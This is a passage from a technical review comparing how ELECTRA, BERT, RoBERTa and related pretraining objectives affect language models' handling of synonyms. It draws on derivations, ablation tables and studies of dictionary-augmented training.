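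RoBERTa-large did better than BERT on both commonsense and most synonym tests. Among the base models, RoBERTa beat BERT in every row of Zhou and colleagues' commonsense results, but it did worse at supplying synonyms in Kwon and colleagues' later study and at matching questions that differed by one synonym. The larger training set evidently helped RoBERTa-base with everyday inference but not with synonyms.

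Fine-tuned models do rank in the same order on synonym and commonsense questions when both come from the same task, as with the SQuAD questions that Kwon and colleagues labelled by hand. But this is weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are related, because a model that is better at answering questions in general will do better on both.

ELECTRA is hard to rank on synonym knowledge because QADS is its only direct synonym test. Ni and Kao's tasks included MRPC, in which a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. Without fine-tuning, ELECTRA-large had an F1 of 70.0 and RoBERTa-large 61.9. Labelling every pair a paraphrase would have scored 81.2, so neither result shows much knowledge of meaning.

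Lin and colleagues presented QADS as a test of commonsense knowledge, but ELECTRA's results on direct tests of everyday inference suggest that its 22% does not reflect a general lack of that knowledge. ELECTRA beat BERT and RoBERTa on all eight of Peng and colleagues' benchmarks and learned HellaSwag from 32 examples far better than RoBERTa did. It could still have a specific weakness with synonyms, since none of these benchmarks tests whether a model keeps its answer when a synonym replaces a word.

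## How pretraining and added word knowledge change the handling of synonyms

Neither masked language modelling nor ELECTRA's pretraining task, replaced token detection, tests whether two words mean the same thing. ELECTRA's task labels some synonyms as errors, so in theory it could make a model too sensitive to reworded text. But this seems to happen rarely, and when both kinds of model are trained on the same text, ELECTRA does better on paraphrase and question-answering tasks. No experiment has compared the two pretraining tasks on synonyms alone. In the closest experiment, researchers stopped ELECTRA's training from treating WordNet synonyms as errors, and the model then lost fewer correct answers when synonyms replaced words in its input.

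### How a synonym becomes an error

Suppose the training text contains "the chef cooked the meal" and "cooked" is hidden. A masked language model's loss at that position is −log p(cooked), so giving probability to "prepared" doesn't reduce the loss on this sentence. Over the whole corpus, though, the loss is lowest when the model gives some probability to every word that fits.

ELECTRA trains two networks together. The generator is a small masked language model with the loss above. For each hidden position, it draws a word at random according to its own probabilities and puts that word into the text. The discriminator, which is the network people later use, reads the result and estimates for every token t the probability D(t) that it is the original. Its loss is

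loss(RTD) = −Σ log D(t) − Σ log(1 − D(t))

where the first sum runs over the original tokens and the second over the replaced ones. If the generator happens to draw "cooked", the token counts as original. If it draws "prepared", the label is "replaced", just as it would be for "painted". The loss then penalises the discriminator for accepting a good paraphrase.

Clark and colleagues minimise the sum of the two losses, with the discriminator's multiplied by 50 because a yes-or-no question produces much smaller losses than a choice among 30,000 words. They don't train the generator to fool the discriminator. When they tried this, the generator became worse at predicting hidden words (58% correct, down from 65%) and put most of its probability on a single word. The discriminator trained with it also did worse on GLUE.

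### What a perfect discriminator would learn

Across the corpus, "prepared" is sometimes a replacement and sometimes the original word. What the discriminator learns about it depends on how often each case occurs, which a short calculation can show for a single position. Let p be the probability that a word really occurs in a given context, q the probability that the generator proposes it there, and m the share of positions that the training hides. The discriminator can encounter the word in three ways:

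- The position was not hidden and the text has this word, with probability (1 − m)p. The label is "original".
- The position was hidden, the text had this word and the generator guessed it, with probability mpq. The label is again "original".
- The position was hidden, the text had another word and the generator proposed this one, with probability m(1 − p)q. The label is "replaced".

The discriminator's loss is lowest when D equals the share of these cases in which the label is "original". Adding up the three probabilities gives the denominator, which simplifies to

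P(original) = ((1 − m)p + mpq) / ((1 − m)p + mq)

This is Clark and colleagues' formula for D, written with the masking rate m instead of the number of unmasked tokens per masked token. If the generator's estimate is exactly right (q = p), the formula reduces to 1 − m + mp. The table shows its values for the chef's sentence, using made-up probabilities and ELECTRA-base's masking rate of 0.15.

| Word | Real probability p | Generator's probability q | P(original) |
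|---|---|---|---|
| cooked | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.895 |
| prepared | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.865 |
| burned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.865 |
| prepared, if the generator overrates it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.688 |
| prepared, if the generator underrates it | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.955 |

"Prepared" and "burned" get the same value because they are equally common in this context, although only "prepared" means much the same as "cooked". The ideal discriminator's output depends on how often people use a word in a context and how far off the generator's estimate of that frequency is. Meaning matters only as far as it affects those frequencies. The same is true of an ideal masked language model, whose output is p. In theory, then, replaced token detection doesn't especially penalize synonyms, and with an accurate generator, even "prepared" is probably original.

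This is an idealisation that assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity and training text and a generator that stays fixed, and ignores the other replaced words in the sentence. ELECTRA's real generator keeps changing during training, and Clark and colleagues got the best results when it was between a quarter and half the discriminator's size. A generator that small will give many words the wrong probability, and the discriminator will learn to treat words whose probability is too high as more likely to be replacements. If small generators overestimate the probability of synonyms more than that of other words, the discriminator would learn to treat synonyms in particular this way, but none of the studies of ELECTRA's training discussed here tests this.

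### How often this happens

In *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) estimated how often masked language modelling counts a synonym as a mistake. In one example, the model predicts "main function" where the text has "primary function". They ran BERT models on a sample of Wikipedia text and looked up each wrong prediction in WordNet. About 1.4% of BERT-base's wrong predictions and 1.6% of BERT-large's were listed synonyms of the original word. About 7% of the text sequences contained at least one such case.

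These figures leave out reasonable predictions that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. But the lookup ignores word senses, so some of the listed synonyms won't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee, who did check senses, also found very few synonyms among BERT's predictions.

This probably affects a tiny share of ELECTRA's training labels. If training hides 15% of tokens and the generator guesses 65% of them correctly, about 5% of all tokens end up replaced. If 1.4% of those replacements are synonyms, the discriminator receives a misleading label for roughly one token in 1,400. This estimate is rough because the 1.4% comes from BERT, and ELECTRA's generator samples words according to their probability instead of always choosing the most probable one. These labels could still have a disproportionate effect, since they are the only ones that directly contrast a word with its synonym in the same sentence.

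### Training that accepts synonyms

Zhang and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. The first, which they call hard correction, uses a table of WordNet synonyms. When the generator predicts a synonym of the hidden word, its loss ignores that position and the discriminator's label becomes "original". The second, soft regularisation, uses no dictionary. It adds a penalty based on the static vectors e of the original and predicted words, averaged over the N hidden positions:

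penalty = (1/N) Σ (1 − cos(e(original), e(predicted)))

The penalty pulls together the vectors of the predicted word and the word in the text, whatever their relation. If the model predicts "hot" where the text has "cold", those two vectors also move closer.

The researchers pretrained ELECTRA-small from scratch in each version, fine-tuned it on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it with TextFlint, a toolkit that alters test items automatically. One test replaces words with WordNet synonyms, and another adds a distracting sentence based on an altered question and a fake answer. The table shows the exact-match score in per cent for the synonym test and the drop in points for both tests.

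| Version of ELECTRA-small | Original items | With synonyms | Drop from synonyms | Drop from distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.67 | 74.67 | 6.00 | 54.95 |
| Hard correction | 82.33 | 79.67 | 2.66 | 48.46 |
| Soft regularisation | 78.67 | 75.67 | 3.00 | 41.64 |

Accepting synonyms during pretraining more than halved the drop, but the evidence is thin. All the scores in the synonym test are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that the test had about 300 questions. If so, the standard model lost a net 18 correct answers and the model with hard correction lost 8. Each model was trained only once, so chance could explain part of this ten-question difference. Hard correction also used the same dictionary as the test, WordNet, so the model may have learned WordNet's particular pairs more than synonymy in general.

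Soft regularisation, which did not use a synonym list, reduced the drop almost as much. Both methods also helped against distracting sentences, where knowing synonyms should matter less. They may therefore have made the model more robust in general, not just better at handling synonyms.

Zhang and colleagues' test is a second direct test of ELECTRA on text reworded with synonyms, and its result differs sharply from the QADS result. The standard ELECTRA-small lost 6 points here, but on QADS the model of the same size lost almost 50, falling from 70.1% to 20.3%. The tests differ, because SQuAD 1.1 has no unanswerable questions and QADS sometimes replaces several words in a question. But if replaced token detection made ELECTRA unable to cope with synonyms, ELECTRA-small should not have kept more than nine tenths of its score in Zhang and colleagues' test. This makes a fault in the QADS data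 or scoring even more likely.

Hard correction also raised average scores on the development sets of GLUE, a general language benchmark, from 80.4 to 81.4 for ELECTRA-small, from 87.7 to 88.4 for ELECTRA-base and from 82.9 to 83.5 for BERT-base. About two thirds of ELECTRA-small's gain came from CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. Its scores on sentence similarity and on paraphrases from news text, where synonyms should matter most, were flat or slightly lower. When the researchers built the table from neighbours in a static vector space instead of from WordNet, ELECTRA-small's average rose only to 80.6. They attribute this to noise in the neighbour lists, which is plausible because such lists tend to include antonyms.

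### Where ELECTRA's advantage comes from

If the yes-or-no question caused most of ELECTRA's behaviour, it would be a more likely explanation for how ELECTRA handles synonyms. Clark and colleagues tested whether it does by training several base-size models on the same text, each combining features of BERT and ELECTRA.

| Pretraining task | GLUE |
|---|---|
| BERT: predict the hidden words | 82.2 |
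| Predict the original words where the generator has filled the gaps | 82.4 |
| Judge only the positions that the training had hidden | 82.4 |
| Predict the original word at every position | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA: judge every position | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning at every position instead of at 15% of them. A model that predicts the original word at every position gains 2.1 of the 2.8 points. Judging words instead of predicting them adds the other 0.7.

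In *MC-BERT*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2020) argue instead that ELECTRA learns fast mainly because its task is easy. When they computed the discriminator's loss at only half the positions, its scores early in training barely changed. When they made it choose the original word from the whole vocabulary, its scores fell considerably. The two sets of results are compatible, because half of the positions is still far more than 15%, and Xu and colleagues looked only at the first fifth of training, when an easy task helps most.

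Their main criticism is that an easy task teaches less about meaning. They support it with a calculation. Let X be the original sentence, R the version with replacements and Z the list of yes-or-no labels. Anyone who knows X and R can work out Z, but knowing R and Z does not reveal which words were there originally. The remaining uncertainty, or entropy H, is therefore larger for the words than for the labels:

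H(X | R) > H(Z | R)

A model that recovers the words must thus learn more than one that only finds the labels. But much of the extra information may concern which of several equally suitable words the writer happened to choose, and a model should ignore that choice when it handles synonyms.

MC-BERT replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. At each position, the model chooses between several words from a small generator and "none of the above", which is correct if the word in the text is original. Xu and colleagues trained MC-BERT, ELECTRA and a RoBERTa-style masked language model on the same books and Wikipedia text, with the same amount of computation. The table shows their final GLUE scores. The last row also includes two tasks not listed in the table.

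| Task | Masked language model | ELECTRA | MC-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 57.4 | 64.3 | 62.1 |
| Paraphrases in news text (MRPC) | 83.2 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 63.1 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Inference, large dataset (MNLI) | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| Average without CoLA | 84.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

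MC-BERT has a higher average than ELECTRA when CoLA is left out, but this lead comes entirely from RTE and MRPC, which have only a few thousand training examples each. Xu and colleagues conclude from the average that MC-BERT learns more about meaning, though ELECTRA is ahead on all the other tasks in it, including question matching and sentence similarity. ELECTRA also beats the masked language model on all three tasks that compare sentences for meaning, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. These tasks don't isolate synonyms, but a model that treated synonyms as errors should do worse on them.

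### Harder choices and harder replacements

In *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) accept the criticism of the yes-or-no task, but they keep the task and add a second one. Their model, TEAMS, also has to pick the original word at each hidden position from a list of six, and the five wrong options come from the generator. In the chef's sentence, the list might be "cooked", "prepared", "made", "served", "ate" and "ordered". TEAMS-base scored 85.6 on GLUE, against 84.6 for ELECTRA-base trained on the same text, and its exact match on SQuAD 2.0 was 3 points higher. Shen and colleagues also changed the architecture, so the new task may not account for all of the improvement.

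TEAMS and MC-BERT are both stricter about synonyms than ELECTRA, because they are trained to choose "cooked" over "prepared" even when the sentence gives no reason to. TEAMS still improved on all the benchmark averages, so this strictness doesn't seem to do much harm, at least on tests where synonyms matter little.

*Learning to Sample Replacements for ELECTRA Pre-Training* offers similar evidence. It changes how the generator chooses its replacements. In standard ELECTRA, the chance of choosing a word equals the generator's probability for it. Here, it is also proportional to the loss that the discriminator is expected to have on that word:

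chance of choosing w ∝ q(w) × expected loss(w)

The training therefore concentrates on replacements that the discriminator misclassifies as original words. The method also adjusts the generator's loss so that the generator produces the original word less often. With both changes, the discriminator's accuracy at the hidden positions fell from 81% to 72%, which confirms that the replacements were harder to detect.

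Synonyms should be among the hardest replacements for a discriminator to spot, so this method probably labels more of them as errors. Even so, ELECTRA-small's exact match on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 68.9% to as much as 73.2%, and ELECTRA-base's from 82.4% to 83.0%. The small model's score on news paraphrases fell by about half a point, while the base model's rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The paper doesn't report how many of the harder replacements were synonyms, so these results are only indirect evidence that treating synonyms as errors does little harm.

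### Opposite pulls on the word vectors

In ELECTRA, the generator and the discriminator share one set of static vectors, so both losses change them. The DeBERTaV3 paper argues that the losses pull these vectors in opposite directions, which it calls a "tug-of-war". Masked language modelling brings words with similar meanings together because they fit the same gaps, while replaced token detection pushes them apart because the discriminator has to tell "cooked" from "prepared" in the same sentence.

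To test the idea, they trained one version in which the two networks share their vectors, as in ELECTRA, and one with separate vectors. They also trained a third version with their own compromise. In that version, the discriminator's static vectors are

e(discriminator) = e(generator) + Δ

and replaced token detection can change only Δ. The discriminator thus benefits from what the generator learns about words without disturbing it. For each version, they took a random tenth of the vocabulary and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The table also shows accuracy on MultiNLI and exact match on SQuAD 2.0. The first row is the original DeBERTa, which has no generator.

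| Version (base size) | Average cosine, generator | Average cosine, discriminator | MultiNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling only | – | – | 86.3 | 79.3 |
| Shared vectors | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.8 | 83.5 |
| Separate vectors | 0.45 | 0.02 | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| Generator's vectors plus Δ | 0.45 | 0.29 | 89.3 | 84.5 |

The difference between 0.45 and 0.02 shows that the two tasks arrange the vocabulary very differently. Nearly all pairs in a random sample of words are unrelated, so the higher average means that even unrelated words, such as "giraffe" and "parliament", have similar vectors. He and colleagues take it as a sign that the generator's vectors capture meaning better, but that doesn't follow. Testing whether replaced token detection separates synonyms would require comparing the cosines of synonyms with those of antonyms and random pairs, a comparison the paper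 does not report.

Judging by the task scores, the tug-of-war seems to have limited consequences. A discriminator whose vectors were not trained by masked language modelling scored only 0.5 points lower on MultiNLI than one with shared vectors. Clark and colleagues found a similar benefit from sharing, which raised the GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3. They suggest that masked language modelling trains static vectors well because it adjusts the vectors of every word in the vocabulary at each step, while the discriminator adjusts only those of words that appear in the text. Much of the information about synonyms in ELECTRA's static vectors may therefore come from its generator.

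The opposite pull could still help explain why cosine similarity works poorly on sentence vectors from ELECTRA's top layers. The discriminator's last layer is trained only to detect whether a word is original, which puts little pressure on it to keep words with similar meanings close together.

### Training text, size and fine-tuning

ELECTRA, BERT and RoBERTa also differ in ways unrelated to the pretraining task. Shen and colleagues trained BERT, ELECTRA and TEAMS once on BERT's corpus and once on a corpus about ten times as large. The table shows GLUE averages and SQuAD exact-match scores for the base-size models.

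| Model | Corpus | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 billion tokens | 83.5 | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| ELECTRA | 3.3 billion tokens | 84.6 | 83.9 | 78.6 |
| TEAMS | 3.3 billion tokens | 85.6 | 85.2 | 81.6 |
| BERT | 33 billion tokens | 84.3 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| ELECTRA | 33 billion tokens | 86.3 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| TEAMS | 33 billion tokens | 87.2 | 86.1 | 82.7 |

Pretraining on the larger corpus raised BERT's SQuAD 2.0 score by 5.6 points, while switching to ELECTRA's pretraining task on the smaller corpus raised it by 5.3. With the larger corpus, ELECTRA's lead shrank to 2.5 points on SQuAD 2.0 and to less than a point on SQuAD 1.1. The models with the larger corpus probably also trained for longer, so the extra text may not explain the whole improvement. Comparing a published ELECTRA with a published BERT is weak evidence about the effect of the pretraining task unless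 their corpora match.

Model size also has a large effect. On the smaller corpus, going from small (14 million parameters) to base (110 million) raised BERT's GLUE score by 4.9 points, while changing the task raised it by 1.8 points in the small size and 1.2 in the base size. Cao and colleagues found that larger models were also better at supplying synonyms when asked.

The vocabulary determines which words a model treats as single units. Hard correction does nothing for a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 63% of the vocabulary, excluding function words, had a WordNet synonym. DeBERTaV3, with 128,000 tokens, can represent many more words whole than BERT, with about 30,000. No study seems to have tested how much this matters for synonyms.

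Fine-tuning can hide or exaggerate differences between models. Xu and colleagues found that the three models they compared scored similarly on tasks with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and differed most on the small tasks. Part of ELECTRA's published lead on SQuAD 2.0 may also come from its output layer, which Clark and colleagues made more elaborate than BERT's, with a separate classifier for whether a question has an answer.

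The largest recent comparison holds most of these factors constant. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same architecture and the same English web text in the same order, up to 100 billion tokens, but varied the training objective: masked language modelling, next-word prediction, or one followed by the other. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds.

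Masked language modelling generally did better than next-word prediction, above all on question answering. Next-word prediction was ahead early in training and did as well or better at labelling single words, for example as names. Models that spent the first quarter of their training steps on next-word prediction and the rest on masked language modelling beat those that used masked language modelling for the same total number of steps. Models for document search did better with more words hidden, while the best masking rate for other tasks depended on the model's size.

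The pretraining task makes a difference even when text and architecture are the same, but the better choice depends on what the model has to do. The study doesn't settle anything about ELECTRA, because none of the 38 models learned by replaced token detection. It also has no synonym test. The nearest task is question matching, and the researchers average its scores with those for sentiment and inference in their main results. Because they released all the models, others could run synonym tests on them without the differences in training text that complicate comparisons of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama.

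### Adding knowledge from a dictionary

A dictionary could supply knowledge of synonyms that pretraining on raw text may not teach. In *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, Loureiro and Jorge (2022) tested how much BERT-large already knows by giving it a vocabulary of word senses. Their model, SynBERT, has an extra vocabulary entry for each of WordNet's 117,000 synsets. To make each entry, they averaged BERT's contextual vectors for words that people had marked with that sense, combined the result with BERT's vectors for the dictionary definition, and converted it into the format of BERT's static vectors. They did not train BERT any further.

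SynBERT can fill a blank with a particular word sense. Its first answer to "A mouse is a kind of ___" is "rat" when the prompt specifies the animal and "computer keyboard" when it specifies the computer device. Neither is a correct broader term, but the model clearly responds to the specified sense. Given a definition in the prompt and about 5,000 common senses to choose from, it ranked the right antonym first 38% of the time and the right broader term first 29% of the time.

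The test can't include synonyms, because words like "sofa" and "couch" belong to the same WordNet synset and so share a single entry. Their synonymy is taken from WordNet rather than learned by BERT. But the test does show how much ambiguity lowers BERT's scores. Loureiro and Jorge scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. Replacing an ordinary word in the prompt with a sense entry raised this from 0.18 to 0.23, and adding a definition as well raised it to 0.32. Some of BERT's poor results on prompts without context may therefore arise because the prompts don't specify which sense of a word is meant.

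Loureiro and Jorge also compared prompts with a simpler method that ignores the relation being tested and picks the sense whose vector is closest to the prompt word's. On WordNet's relations, this method scored 0.38, while prompts without definitions scored 0.30. On ConceptNet's everyday relations, such as what a pen is for, it scored only 0.08, while the prompts scored 0.19. Closeness between vectors thus reflects dictionary relations much better than everyday knowledge, which supports treating the two as different kinds of knowledge.

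Since SynBERT's entries come from BERT's own vectors, Loureiro and Jorge don't expect them to improve the model on other tasks. Three other methods train the network itself. LIBERT, which Lauscher and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a task to BERT's pretraining in which the model judges whether two words are similar in meaning. The positive examples include WordNet synonyms. LIBERT beat an otherwise similar BERT on nine of ten GLUE scores and on three tests of replacing difficult words with simpler ones. The word replacement results are more relevant to synonyms, because the simpler word must have nearly the same meaning as the original.

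SenseBERT, which Levine and colleagues introduced in the same year, is trained to predict both the hidden word and its broad WordNet category, such as food or artifact. The added category prediction improved its results on tests of word senses. But the categories are too broad to teach synonyms, since a sofa and a saxophone are both artifacts. Unlike masked language modelling alone, category prediction rewards the model for choosing the right kind of thing even when it misses the exact word.

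LexFit (Vulić et al., 2021) fine-tunes an already pretrained model on pairs of related words. The resulting word vectors did better than those from fastText and the original model on four kinds of word-level task in eight languages, and the method worked even with fairly few pairs. A model can't learn the whole vocabulary from a short list, so most of the information must already have been in the network, in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture well.

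LIBERT's gains don't show whether the dictionary added new knowledge or made existing knowledge easier to use. For ELECTRA, the only comparable evidence is Rep and colleagues' experiment with word similarity ratings, which gave no sign that ELECTRA has less word knowledge than BERT.
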